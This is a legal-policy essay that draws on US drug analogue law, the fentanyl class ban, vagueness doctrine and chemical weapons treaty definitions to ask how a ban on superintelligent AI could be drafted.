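# Lessons from analogue drug laws and the chemical weapons general purpose criterion for defining prohibited AI

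## Why some bans cannot be written as lists

Analogue drug laws and the general purpose criterion of the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibit things that nobody has listed, including some that nobody has yet made. Legislators turn to such rules when makers can alter a product faster than officials can amend a list. This problem has existed in drug law, arms control and export control for decades. Legislators who want to prohibit advanced AI now face it too, because the technology changes from month to month.

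Bans on products usually name what they prohibit in an official list, which lawyers call a schedule. Anyone can look up whether a substance is on the schedule, and at trial a chemist can say whether the seized powder is a listed substance. But if a maker changes one feature of a product, the schedule doesn't cover the new version until someone amends the list.

Amending a list can be slow. The Eleventh Circuit recounted one example, the scheduling of MDMA (ecstasy), in *United States v. Carlson* (1996). Dealers produced MDMA in the early 1980s because it affected users much as an older drug, MDA, did, but only MDA was on the strictest US schedule, and MDMA was not on any. The two molecules differ by one methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens attached). In 1984 the Drug Enforcement Administration proposed to list MDMA. An administrative judge heard 33 witnesses over nine days and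 recommended a looser schedule, but the head of the agency put MDMA on the strictest one from November 1986. A court of appeals threw out that decision in 1987. The agency took MDMA off the schedule in January 1988 and put it back in March.

A temporary order had made MDMA illegal in 1985, so the gap did not last the full four years. The Analogue Act, a federal statute in force from October 1986, finally closed it with a different kind of rule. The Act treated certain unlisted substances, called analogues, as listed because they resembled a listed one. The Eleventh Circuit held that MDMA automatically became an analogue when the court of appeals struck it from the schedule.

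### Six ways to cover what is not listed

Legislators have used six techniques to extend bans beyond a list, and one is resemblance to a listed item. To compare them, suppose a school has banned three brands of energy drink by name, and pupils start bringing in a fourth.

| Technique | What the rule covers | The school's version |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Anything that sufficiently resembles a listed item | "The three brands, and any drink substantially like them" |
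| Family definition | Every member of a class that shares a described structure | "Any soft drink with added caffeine" |
| Effect | Anything able to produce a stated effect, whatever its ingredients | "Any drink that keeps a child awake" |
| Purpose | Anything within a broad class, unless the holder has a permitted use for it | "Any stimulant drink, unless it is for the pupil's own lunch and in a lunch-sized amount" |
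| The seller's knowledge | Any item at all, if the seller knows of a forbidden use or buyer | "The corner shop may sell no drink to a customer who it knows will resell it to pupils" |
| Threshold | Anything above a stated number | "Any drink with more than 150 milligrams of caffeine per litre" |

Drug laws have tried defining banned substances by their similarity to listed drugs, by chemical family and by effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines weapons by purpose. Under its general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity held fit that purpose. Export controls use thresholds as well as rules based on what the seller knows, which are called catch-all controls.

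These techniques require very different evidence. The school can send a can to a laboratory to measure its exact caffeine content. A laboratory could also test whether the drink keeps children awake, though it would need volunteers and somebody would have to choose the dose. Laboratory tests cannot settle on their own whether two drinks are "substantially like" each other, because the answer depends on which features count. Nor can they show what the pupil with twelve cans in a rucksack meant to do with them.

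### Catching too much, catching too little

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers things its writers had no reason to ban, and under-inclusive when it misses things they meant to ban. One rule can be both. A ban on "any soft drink with added caffeine" covers ordinary cola but misses an energy drink made with a different stimulant. The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* adopts the researcher Jonas Schuett's tests for legal definitions, which put avoiding these two faults first. A definition should also be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The review acknowledges that the tests can conflict. Precision and flexibility clearly do, because the caffeine threshold is the most precise of the school's rules and the easiest to sidestep.

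Definitions that were right at first also become outdated. The same review describes US export controls of the 1990s that defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, 195 million theoretical operations per second. As computers got faster, officials had to revise the number six times within a decade. The controls still did little to keep computing power from US adversaries, and they possibly harmed American manufacturers.

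People can try to escape a rule in two ways, and the difference affects how legislators can respond. A design-around is a lawful change to a product that takes it just outside the rule's wording. A drinks company that cuts its recipe to 149 milligrams per litre has designed around the school's threshold. Evasion is the unlawful concealment of conduct that the rule covers, such as pouring the banned drink into a water bottle. States also design around rules. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and, as *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts, the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit.

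Making MDMA in 1983 was a design-around, but by late 1987 the group in *Carlson* was evading the law by producing twenty kilograms a month in a Mexican laboratory and shipping it to California for sale. Better policing can reduce evasion but not design-arounds, which break no rule. Only different wording can prevent those. Five of the six techniques try to do so by giving up the precise boundary that makes design-arounds possible, while a threshold keeps a precise boundary but moves it to a feature that the maker may find hard to change. Without a precise boundary, honest people may no longer be able to tell where the law begins.

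### Vagueness and the guilty mind

American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague to satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process, calling them "void for vagueness." The usual statement of the doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983). A criminal statute must be definite enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids, and it must be drafted so that it does not encourage arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement.

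The facts of the case show why the doctrine also limits enforcers. A California law required people who were loitering or wandering the streets to give "credible and reliable" identification if an officer had grounds to stop them. Police detained or arrested Edward Lawson about fifteen times in under two years, and he was prosecuted twice. The statute did not define what counted as enough identification. When the justices asked for examples, the state's lawyers said that a jogger without papers might satisfy one officer with a name and address, while another officer might want answers about the route. The Court called the limit on enforcers the more important half of the doctrine, and recalled its own warning from 1876 against a legislature that casts "a net large enough to catch all possible offenders" and leaves the courts to decide who was rightly caught. That warning applies with some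 force to anyone drafting a rule for products that do not exist yet, because the obvious way to cover unknown products is to write the rule broadly.

Defendants seldom win vagueness challenges, however. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a strong presumption that federal statutes are valid. Courts usually consider only whether the law was clear enough for the facts of the case, so a person whose conduct clearly falls within the ban cannot argue that it is unclear for other people's conduct. The government does sometimes lose. One court refused to apply a "substantially similar" drug law to a substance on which scientists had reached no consensus. In *Johnson v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down an entire sentencing clause covering conduct that presented "a serious potential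 risk" of injury, even though some crimes clearly fit it.

The briefing also discusses how Congress might protect a statute from such challenges, and suggests that California's law might have survived if it had listed acceptable identity documents. A list is sensible for identity documents because they change slowly, but drugs and software change quickly, so listing them would bring back the problems of a drug schedule.

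Its other suggestion is the mental element (*mens rea* or *scienter*), which is what an accused person must have known, intended or recklessly ignored to be guilty. Courts often rely on it when a statute is unclear, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). An Illinois village required a licence to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that displayed pipes and coloured rolling papers near drug magazines and a guide for marijuana growers, sued before anyone had prosecuted it. The justices upheld the ordinance. They reasoned that a retailer could hardly market an item for a particular use without intending that use, so a shopkeeper would not come under the "marketed for use" rule by accident. They added that courts judge business regulation less strictly because firms can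 read the law in advance and ask officials what it means.

The officials in this village might not have been much help, since the attorney who drafted the ordinance, the village president and the police chief all gave testimony that showed confusion about which items it covered. The Court acknowledged the risk of discriminatory enforcement and left it for a later case.

*Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, objects that a mental element often cannot cure a law's vagueness in the way courts expect. It typically requires knowledge of the facts, and a person can know every fact without knowing that the law applies to them. The pupil with the fourth brand can read the ingredients on the can but cannot tell from them whether the teachers will find it "substantially like" the other three, and adding the word "knowingly" to the rule would not help. This objection seems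 right, but it is weaker against a statute under which the accused must have known that the conduct was unlawful, since such a person can hardly claim to have had no warning. Whether a mental element helps therefore depends heavily on what exactly the accused must have known, the question that the Supreme Court took up for drug analogues in *McFadden v. United States* (2015).

### Why AI raises the problem now

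Bills in the United States and the United Kingdom would ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Superintelligence roughly means AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains, but it has no settled definition. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also outlaw any system with a listed trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A different Senate bill, from 2025, uses long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance as criteria, according to a summary on the bill-tracking site CongressDocket. Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, a November 2026 post for the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, applies the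 term to persistent, goal-directed agents that "exceed human experts along multiple dimensions", a description that some systems already on the market arguably meet. The term is also entering everyday official use. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the US standards agency revised in September 2026, puts the agency's work on testing, guidelines and standards under that heading. Such usage matters in court because judges in many countries give a statutory term its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts meant. There is also no agreed test for superintelligence. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collected 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, and reported doubts about whether the usual benchmarks, some of them exams written for people, measure general ability.

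### Five questions for any such law

The texts of a drug statute and an arms treaty have little in common, but five questions let us compare them and judge whether a technique that worked on molecules would work on an AI model.

- What must the authorities prove? It may be a structure, an effect, a number or a state of mind, and some of these are much harder to establish than others.
- Who decides whether the rule covers a given thing? With a schedule, an agency decides once for everybody, and in *Carlson* the judges refused to let a defendant reopen the listing of MDMA in a criminal trial. With a similarity rule, the question can come up afresh in every prosecution.
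- When does the maker learn the answer? It could be before any work begins, before sale, or only after an arrest. For AI, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* adds the test of "ex ante clarity", under which a developer could tell before releasing a model, and ideally before building it, whether the rule applies.
- How did people get round it? Design-arounds point to a fault in the wording. Evasion points to weak detection or enforcement.
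- Whom did it catch by mistake? Wrongful convictions are only part of this. As the justices noted in *Hoffman Estates*, people who cannot see a boundary keep much further away from it than they need to, and a chemist who drops a harmless line of research for that reason will not appear in any court record.

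## The US Federal Analogue Act: banning what is "substantially similar"

The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, which Congress passed in October 1986, bans substances because they resemble drugs already on a federal schedule of controlled drugs. There were five schedules, numbered in decreasing order of danger, and the Attorney General could add to them. But a chemist could alter a listed molecule slightly and sell a product that worked the same way and was not on any schedule. In *United States v. Galecki*, Collins (2023), writing for the Ninth Circuit, a federal court of appeals, called this "a significant loophole". The Eleventh Circuit noted in *Carlson* that the spread of MDMA helped prompt the Act.

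### What the statute requires

Congress wrote two short provisions. The first defines an analogue, and it sits in the part of the drug statutes that opens with the U.S. Code's *Congressional findings and declarations*. The definition has three clauses:

- Clause (i) concerns structure. The substance has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in schedule I or II.
- Clause (ii) concerns actual effect. The substance stimulates or depresses the central nervous system or causes hallucinations, and does so to a degree "substantially similar to or greater than" a drug in either schedule.
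- Clause (iii) concerns claimed or intended effect. A particular person represents the substance as having an effect of that kind and strength, or intends it to.

The statute does not define how similar "substantially similar" is, or which features of a molecule count. Clause (iii) depends on the person as well as the substance, so the same powder could meet it when held by a dealer who tells buyers it will get them high, but not when held by someone who makes no such claim.

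The second provision, the U.S. Code's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*, requires courts to treat an analogue as a schedule I drug "to the extent intended for human consumption". Schedule I is for the most dangerous substances with no accepted medical use, and it carries the heaviest penalties. An unlisted substance that resembles a schedule II drug therefore falls under a stricter schedule than the drug itself. Collins called this rule "draconian" and observed that it is why so much depends on the definition of an analogue.

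The Act applies only to substances intended for human consumption, which keeps most of the chemical industry outside it. A factory can buy a solvent that resembles a drug if nobody intends people to consume it. The Sixth Circuit, in reasoning that the Eleventh Circuit adopted, gave growing crystals as an example of a legitimate use and thought the requirement would discourage arbitrary prosecutions. The definition also excludes approved medicines, as well as experimental drugs if the holder follows the terms of a research exemption.

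### Whether "or" means "and"

The word "or" links the three clauses, so on a literal reading a substance needs to satisfy only one of them. That reading would have odd results. Flour sold as cocaine would be an analogue under clause (iii), and a food additive with no effect on the brain would be one under clause (i) if its chemical structure were substantially similar to a listed drug's.

Most courts therefore require clause (i) plus either clause (ii) or clause (iii). The trial judge in the case that became the Second Circuit's *United States v. Roberts* (2004) found the grammar inconclusive, because the "which" that opens each of the later clauses could refer to either "substance" or "chemical structure". The judge relied on the Act's purpose and legislative history to decide that structure and effect were both necessary. The Third, Fourth, Seventh, Eighth and Tenth Circuits have read the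 Act the same way. The Eleventh once expressly left the question open, and the Fifth stated the test in its literal form in 1990 without discussing the issue.

Congress worded a related rule more clearly than the Analogue Act. That rule, in the same part of the U.S. Code, covers unlisted substances whose structure is "substantially similar" to that of an anabolic steroid, but only "if" somebody made or marketed them to promote muscle growth or to act like testosterone. The "if" makes it clear that a substance must meet both requirements.

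The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Analogue Act requires prosecutors to prove similarity in both structure and effect. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the government accepted for that case that it had to prove both, so the Court assumed as much. The government made the same concession in *Galecki*. The usual reading requires both, which makes the Act easier to defend in court. It also leaves a gap, since a new drug with heroin's effects but an unrelated structure is not an analogue.

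### How a jury compares two molecules

Benjamin Galecki and Charles Burton Ritchie owned Zencense, a company with about 140 employees that made "spice", a smokable product containing a synthetic cannabinoid (a laboratory-made chemical that produces a high). When federal agents searched its Nevada warehouse in July 2012, the cannabinoid in use was XLR-11, which was not on any federal schedule. Prosecutors charged the two men on the theory that XLR-11 was an analogue of JWH-018, an older cannabinoid on schedule I since March 2011.

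The government called a chemist, Gregory Endres, who said that he looked at each chemical "as a whole". The two molecules had the same core, and in his opinion the differences elsewhere were not significant. A pharmacologist, Jordan Trecki, testified that the molecules' effects were substantially similar. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Felman, Yanes and Breslow, 2024), the defendants' request for a hearing in the Supreme Court, says that Endres agreed under cross-examination that he had applied his own criteria, that "substantially similar" has no scientific definition, and that chemists who disagreed with him about XLR-11 were being reasonable.

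The defence had its own chemists. Gregory Dudley, who chaired the chemistry department at West Virginia University, called one of the differences significant and said scientists had reached a consensus against similarity. As a senior research chemist at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), Arthur Berrier had helped decide whether new compounds resembled listed ones, and he had told the agency that XLR-11 did not. The government answered with a current DEA chemist, Daniel Willenbring, who thought it did. Willenbring and Endres reached the same conclusion but disagreed about which properties of a molecule should be compared.

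The defence petition's claim of a scientific consensus calls for some caution, but it has outside support. In 2013 a federal court in Wisconsin wrote that the "overwhelming weight of opinion in the scientific community" was against finding XLR-11 substantially similar to a controlled drug. Felman and colleagues also cite a forensic chemist's report that a group of independent scientists tried to agree on a method for identifying analogues and disbanded without one.

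In closing, the prosecutor told the jurors that they, not the chemists, should decide the chemistry. The judge instructed them that "substantially similar" had only its everyday meaning. The jury convicted both men over XLR-11 but acquitted them over a second alleged analogue, AM-2201. It acquitted on all counts a co-defendant who had been sent to help run the Nevada warehouse. Galecki and Ritchie each received twenty years in prison, the mandatory minimum for one of the counts. According to the petition, the judge voiced "serious concerns" at sentencing, because a seller might not know a sale was a crime until the jury decided the substance was an analogue.

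Other juries have reached different verdicts in cases involving the same substance, XLR-11. One convicted a man named Way in a case that used the substance's other name, 5-F-UR-144 (Ninth Circuit, 2020). In Texas, a jury acquitted a retailer on every analogue count for selling Zencense's products to the public, although the maker went to prison for selling them. Juries give no reasons, so the Texas jurors may have doubted what the shop's owners knew rather than whether the chemical structures were similar.

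Under the Analogue Act, each jury decides whether a substance is an analogue for its own case only. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged in *United States v. Turcotte* (2005) that a substance's status as an analogue is "not a fact that a defendant can know conclusively ex ante". Even a careful seller cannot get a binding answer from the government. The Second Circuit acknowledged an argument that the Act gives neither Congress nor the DEA any authority to declare something an analogue, and Felman and colleagues complain that the government does not publish a list of the substances it intends to prosecute. The day after the Nevada search, Ritchie invited a DEA agent to tour the company's Florida premises, showed him laboratory reports and gave him samples. The agent had never heard of XLR-11, and testified to telling Ritchie that the steps he was taking seemed to be those necessary to stay within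 the law.

Defendants have had little success keeping this kind of expert opinion from juries. In one appeal over two variants of the opioid fentanyl, the Fourth Circuit found no plain error in admitting a government expert's view on structural similarity, and noted that the defendant could not cite any decision barring such testimony.

### Early vagueness challenges, and a solvent

If chemists disagree and juries differ, the Act seems open to challenge under the void-for-vagueness doctrine. One early challenge succeeded. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), prosecutors in Colorado alleged that a substance called AET was an analogue of two listed hallucinogens, but conceded that scientists did not agree on whether it was similar enough. The judge refused to apply the Act to AET, reasoning that if reputable scientists could not even agree on how to measure similarity, a defendant could not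 work out in advance whether the law applied.

The appeals courts did not extend that ruling to other substances. In *Carlson* the Eleventh Circuit distinguished *Forbes* because no scientist in its case disputed the resemblance of MDMA to MDA. The defendants had also moved their laboratory to Mexico when MDMA first became illegal, which made it hard for them to plead ignorance. In *United States v. Klecker* (2003) the Fourth Circuit relied largely on a comparison of diagrams. Felman and colleagues argue that most of the early decisions involved either a substance that Congress had mentioned while debating the Act or one that the body converts into a listed drug. These were the easiest cases, so they gave the courts little occasion to say what "substantially similar" means for other molecules.

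The solvent 1,4-butanediol belongs to the second group, and the litigation over it covered the chemistry in more detail than most. In 2001 prosecutors charged two men over retail sales from a health food store in New York City. The substance is also a depressant, and the government alleged that it was an analogue of GHB, a drug Congress had put on schedule I the year before. The defendants accepted that the two substances had similar effects and disputed only whether their structures were similar.

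Three experts testified at a hearing. They agreed that the two molecules differ by two atoms and that the body turns the solvent into GHB, but disagreed about whether that amounts to substantial similarity. Two chemistry professors testified for the defence that chemists put the molecules in fundamentally different categories, that their three-dimensional shapes differ, and that a standard laboratory method for classifying chemicals gives significantly different readings for them. The DEA's chemist replied that some of these differences concerned properties, not structure, and emphasised how alike the molecules look in flat diagrams. Both sides described the molecules correctly. The trial judge followed the logic of *Forbes* and dismissed the charges. He added that the government had prosecuted nobody over ten naturally occurring substances that were also chemically related to GHB, which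 suggested a risk of arbitrary enforcement.

The Second Circuit reversed, but it did not accept either of the government's proposed tests by itself. The government first argued that similar diagrams were enough. The judges doubted this, because in another case a change of one or two atoms might make a radical difference. The government also argued that conversion in the body was enough. The defendants replied, reasonably, that the substance is identical to GHB after conversion, not similar to it, so the argument would make the solvent a listed drug rather than an analogue. The judges left both questions open and held that the similar diagrams and the conversion together made the resemblance clear. The ten natural substances might well fall outside the definition, because nobody had shown that the body converted them into GHB or that they had its effects.

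This reasoning solved the problem for one solvent but gave the makers of other molecules very little guidance. The court allowed that disagreement among experts might matter in a less obvious case. The Eighth Circuit had already upheld the Act for the same solvent in *United States v. Washam* (2002). The Second Circuit cited that decision when it noted another point against the New York defendants, that the government had offered to prove they believed their sales were illegal.

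### What the seller must know

That point about belief became central in *McFadden*. In 2011 investigators in Charlottesville, Virginia, began looking into a video store that sold "bath salts", a trade name for powders with effects like those of cocaine and methamphetamine. These powders contained cathinones, a family of stimulants. Stephen McFadden supplied them at $15 a gram, and the store's owner resold them for $30 to $70. He had marketed them to her by comparing them to cocaine and crystal meth. After two undercover purchases, the investigators confronted the owner, who agreed to help them by buying from McFadden five more times.

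At trial, McFadden said he had not known that the law regulated the powders as controlled substances. He asked the judge to tell the jurors that they could convict only if he knew the features that made the powders analogues, including their structure and effects. The government opposed this requirement. The judge instead told the jurors that they could convict only if McFadden had knowingly distributed a substance with effects similar to those of a controlled drug and had intended people to consume it. The jury convicted him on all nine counts. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict, holding that the only mental element specific to analogue cases was the intent that people consume the product.

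The Supreme Court disagreed and set that judgment aside. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned from the main drug statute, which makes it a crime "knowingly" to distribute "a controlled substance". The Analogue Act requires courts to treat analogues as controlled substances, so the government must prove that the accused knew the substance was a controlled one, which it can do in two ways.

- It can show that the accused knew the substance was controlled, under either the schedules or the Analogue Act, without necessarily knowing what it was. Thomas's example was a courier who knows that a white powder is an illegal drug but not which one.
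- It can show that the accused knew which substance it was and knew the features that make it an analogue, without knowing its legal status. Thomas compared this to a person who knows that a packet holds heroin but has no idea that heroin is on a schedule. Ignorance of the law does not usually excuse anyone.

Both sides had asked for a different rule. The government argued that it was enough for the accused to know the substance was illegal under some law, which the justices found too broad. McFadden argued that only knowledge of the substance's features should count. He relied on *Staples v. United States* (1994), a case about whether a gun owner knew that his weapon was a machine gun. SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Court, pointed out that Thomas had written that opinion too and now found an important difference in the wording of the two statutes.

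Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result but not with the idea that knowing a drug's identity is enough. He wrote that everybody knows heroin is illegal, but that people may not know whether a lesser-known drug is. To illustrate, he asked readers which of two cough suppressants is controlled. His doubt applies more strongly to analogues, because a seller can't look up their names on a schedule.

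Prosecutors rarely have a confession, and the Supreme Court confirmed that they can rely on circumstantial evidence, such as concealment, evasive behaviour towards the police, and knowledge that a product gives a high like that of a controlled drug. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the faulty instruction had affected McFadden's verdict.

McFadden had also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague without his stricter version of the mental element. The justices answered that the statute was unambiguous on the question before them, and that a knowledge requirement alleviates concerns about vagueness in any case. They added that, to the extent McFadden thought the similarity test itself indeterminate, his proposal "would do nothing to cure that infirmity". *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano, 2024), the government's reply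 to the Galecki petition, quotes that sentence in full. The justices did not say whether the test is indeterminate.

How far *McFadden* helps with vagueness depends on which route the prosecution takes. The first route largely answers the complaint about fair notice. The second is open to the objection in *Vagueness as Impossibility*, because a seller may know the position of every atom in both molecules and still not know whether the resemblance is "substantial". Felman and colleagues argue similarly and call any finding of such knowledge "inherently fictional". They go too far in applying this to every analogue conviction, because many sellers plainly believe that they are breaking the law. But even the first route is strange if, as the Seventh Circuit said, an analogue's status is unknowable until a jury rules, because prosecutors then actually prove that the seller believed the product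 was illegal and that twelve jurors later agreed.

### Vagueness after *McFadden*

Lower courts have mostly treated the question as settled. Within three months, the Ninth Circuit (2015) briefly rejected a challenge from a defendant named Lane, noting that the trial judge had already required proof that Lane knew he was dealing in analogues. The Second, Seventh and Eighth Circuits have since cited *McFadden* in the same way. Felman and colleagues object that *McFadden* was about the mental element and that the justices never ruled on the similarity test, which seems a fair reading of Thomas's opinion.

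Neil Gorsuch, then a Tenth Circuit judge and now a Supreme Court justice, also described the constitutional question about "substantially similar" as unresolved in *United States v. Makkar* (2015). The trial judge had allowed jurors to infer that two drugs had similar structures from the fact that they had similar effects. Gorsuch held that this error was serious enough to overturn the convictions, writing that as a matter of "common experience and logic" one does not follow from the other. The Act is usually read as requiring two separate tests, and a jury that infers structure from effect applies only one. According to the petition, however, the Seventh and Eighth Circuits let evidence of effect support a finding on structure.

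*Galecki* seemed a good case for resolving it, because XLR-11 was not a product Congress had discussed in 1986, no court had relied on its conversion into a listed drug, and the experts openly disagreed. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless upheld the convictions. It read the statute as requiring two chemicals to share the same arrangement of atoms and bonds "to a large degree or in the main", and found ample evidence of that in Endres's testimony about the common core. The separate tests for effect and for knowledge narrowed the law further. The judges also thought these two defendants "poorly positioned" to complain, because they had kept stock in secret storage units and changed ingredients each time the government listed one.

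The defendants' lawyers said that this made matters worse. By their account, the Ninth Circuit's test depends on whether two molecules share a core and whether their remaining differences alter the "relevant characteristics", which largely means the effect. The core in this case is a very common building block in medicinal chemistry. If later courts apply the test this way, the requirement of similar structure will exclude few substances, and the Act will come close to banning substances by their effect.

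Prelogar and colleagues replied that a law is not vague merely because some cases are hard, and that the statute is clear enough because it gives juries a standard they can apply to evidence. They also relied on a principle from *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), a case about transporting dangerous goods, that a person who deliberately goes "perilously close" to prohibited conduct takes the risk of crossing the line. This is a strong answer to Galecki and Ritchie, but it does not help anyone trying to find out where the line is in order to stay well away from it. The government also made the more practical argument that XLR-11 had been on the schedule for over a decade and the dispute about it was losing importance.

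On 12 November, the Supreme Court denied the petition without giving reasons (*Order List*, 2024). Such a denial does not endorse the lower court's decision. It left the Ninth Circuit's reading in force in the western states and the disagreement with the Tenth Circuit unresolved.

### Labels and substitute ingredients

Sellers have tried to escape the Act mainly through its human consumption requirement. McFadden borrowed the statute's language to label his packets "not for human consumption" and, in some cases, to claim that they contained none of a list of controlled substances or their analogues.

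Zencense did this on a larger scale. It sold spice as potpourri, and Collins recounts that employees had to call the blueberry and chocolate varieties "aromas" and could expect to be fired if they said "flavors". The rest of the business did not fit the label. The company sold mainly to smoke shops and independent convenience stores. Its potpourri cost more than ninety times as much as a real potpourri maker's product and came in varieties with names like "Headhunter" and "DefCon 5 Total Annihilation". Under the company's sales script, staff had to ask an unfamiliar shop whether it sold pipes and end the call if it did not. If it did, they were to say that spice was not for human consumption, just as pipes were for tobacco use only.

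In 2018, Congress amended the U.S. Code so that such a label alone is not enough to establish that a substance was not intended for human consumption. Courts may consider how the seller marketed the product, whether it is useful for its advertised purpose, and how its price compares with that of the product it was sold as. They may also consider whether the defendant "knew or should have known" that people would consume it, which is easier to prove than actual knowledge. The evidence against Zencense fits these factors closely. Its labels were mostly evasion rather than a design-around, because they changed the product's description but not the product or its customers.

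Changing the ingredient, however, does take the product off the schedule. Spice reached the United States in about 2007 and for some years usually contained JWH-018. The government gave notice that it would list JWH-018, and the industry moved to AM-2201 before the listing took effect in March 2011. Congress listed AM-2201 sixteen months later, in July 2012. By then XLR-11 was already one of the two most common ingredients, and it stayed off the schedule for another ten months. The government's expert on the trade testified that the industry "adjusts as the law changes".

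The Analogue Act had been in force for more than twenty years when this began, so it did not stop manufacturers from switching. But it did let prosecutors bring charges over sales of a new substance made before it was listed. The search of Zencense's warehouse took place almost ten months before XLR-11 was scheduled, and without the Act the drug charges would have had no basis. Similar cases followed elsewhere. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Requena* (2020), for instance, concerned two men whom a New York jury had convicted of conspiring to distribute an analogue in synthetic marijuana.

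Switching to an unlisted molecule is a complete defence under a plain schedule, but under the Act it may become evidence for the prosecution. In *Galecki* the judges counted the defendants' repeated switching as evidence that they knew what they were selling, and one of the 2018 factors is whether somebody made or sold an analogue "with the intent to avoid the provisions of existing drug laws". This is hard on the rare seller who changes a recipe because they really are trying to comply, but it removes much of the advantage that a list gives to people who read it for its gaps.

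The Act has not made the schedules unnecessary. The government later listed JWH-018, AM-2201 and XLR-11 by name, after which prosecutors no longer had to prove that these drugs resembled a scheduled one. The Act was a stopgap for XLR-11 for less than a year, but litigation over its use in that period was still going on twelve years after the search.

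## Fentanyl-related substances: banning a family by its chemical structure

In February 2018 the DEA banned a family of opioids by describing the chemical structure that its members share, including drugs that nobody had made yet. The family derives from fentanyl, a synthetic painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, which was already on schedule II because it has medical uses. Laboratories abroad had been altering the fentanyl molecule slightly, and traffickers sold the resulting substances in the United States as uncontrolled drugs.

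The DEA first tried to list these variants one at a time. According to DEA's *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), acetyl fentanyl appeared in 2013, and a series of others followed once the agency had listed it. An emergency power lets the DEA put a drug on schedule I temporarily without the full scientific review, but each order typically took over a year. Between 2015 and early 2018 the agency issued eight such orders, covering seventeen substances. Meanwhile, deaths involving synthetic opioids doubled to about 20,000 in the year to January 2017. In DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2018), the order that introduced the family definition, the agency conceded that its approach had "not been completely effective", because manufacturers responded to each listing with a new modification.

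In the meantime, prosecutors could charge sellers of the variants under the Analogue Act, as the order acknowledged in a footnote, but they had to prove more than they would for a listed drug. Prosecutors told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that trials turned into a "battle of the experts" (*Synthetic Opioids*, 2021). They cited one substance, unrelated to fentanyl, that counted as an analogue in two cases but not in a third. Some offices avoided the Act when they could by charging the seller over a listed drug in the same mixture. That was often possible, since at least 143 of the 194 fentanyl-variant cases that prosecutors recorded in fiscal year 2019 also involved a schedule I drug.

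### A parent molecule and five kinds of change

The DEA defines a "fentanyl-related substance" as one that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five types of change, so combinations count too. Each type specifies a part of the molecule and the kinds of replacement or addition that count. A school would be using a similar rule if it banned any drink made by replacing the sweetener in one brand of cola with another sweetener, its acid with another acid, or both.

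Three of the five changes cover every replacement of a general type. The other two cover only a closed list of attachments, so a chemist who adds something else at those points may avoid the rule. But the chemist can find this out by drawing the molecule before making it, without waiting for a jury to decide.

The definition excludes approved medicines and substances already scheduled by name. The order named no members of the family. The DEA promised to publish names as it identified them, and DEA (2019) listed the first five, but a substance that fits the definition is illegal whether or not the agency has named it. The agency modelled its wording on a British definition of fentanyl variants from 1986.

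Officials disagreed about whether chemical structure alone should be enough to ban a substance. The health department told GAO that the definition should also require an opioid effect, so that it would never cover harmless substances. Congress had taken a similar approach in 2012, when it banned synthetic cannabinoids by a combination of structure and action on a receptor in the body. The DEA answered that, with an effect requirement, nobody could tell whether a new substance was illegal until someone had tested it. Both points are sound, but the requirement would have removed the main advantage of a family definition, which is that makers and police can tell early whether a substance is banned.

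### What prosecutors no longer have to prove

Under the family definition, the government no longer has to prove the Analogue Act's requirements of similar structure, similar effect and intended human consumption. A chemist identifies the substance and shows that it fits the definition. A label reading "not for human consumption" makes no difference. The government must still prove the mental element in *McFadden*, because it comes from the main drug statute.

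Five civil rights and criminal justice organisations complained to GAO that a defendant can no longer argue that the substance is harmless. Justice Department officials thought it unlikely that anyone would be prosecuted over an inactive substance, but confirmed that no guidance specifically covered this situation. Benzylfentanyl's history gives some reason for concern. The DEA listed it in 1985 because it resembled fentanyl and removed it a year later after finding no evidence of abuse potential. The agency drafted the 2018 definition to exclude it. One organisation nevertheless said it knew of at least three people charged since then with schedule I offenses over benzylfentanyl. If so, a precise definition did not protect them, because the people applying the law got it wrong.

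Prosecutors had brought only eight cases under the provision by December 2020, four of them against people who could be considered street-level dealers for larger organisations. The low number could mean that the ban deterred manufacturers, which would fit the DEA's position, or that the class ban was unnecessary, as federal public defenders argued.

### Seven years of temporary control

The 2018 order could last for two years, or three if the DEA had begun proceedings to make it permanent. A permanent listing required a scientific evaluation from the health department, covering eight factors such as a drug's effects and its pattern of abuse. The department had always evaluated one substance at a time, and its officials doubted they could evaluate a class with thousands of possible members, most of which nobody had studied. Only Congress could make the ban permanent without that evaluation.

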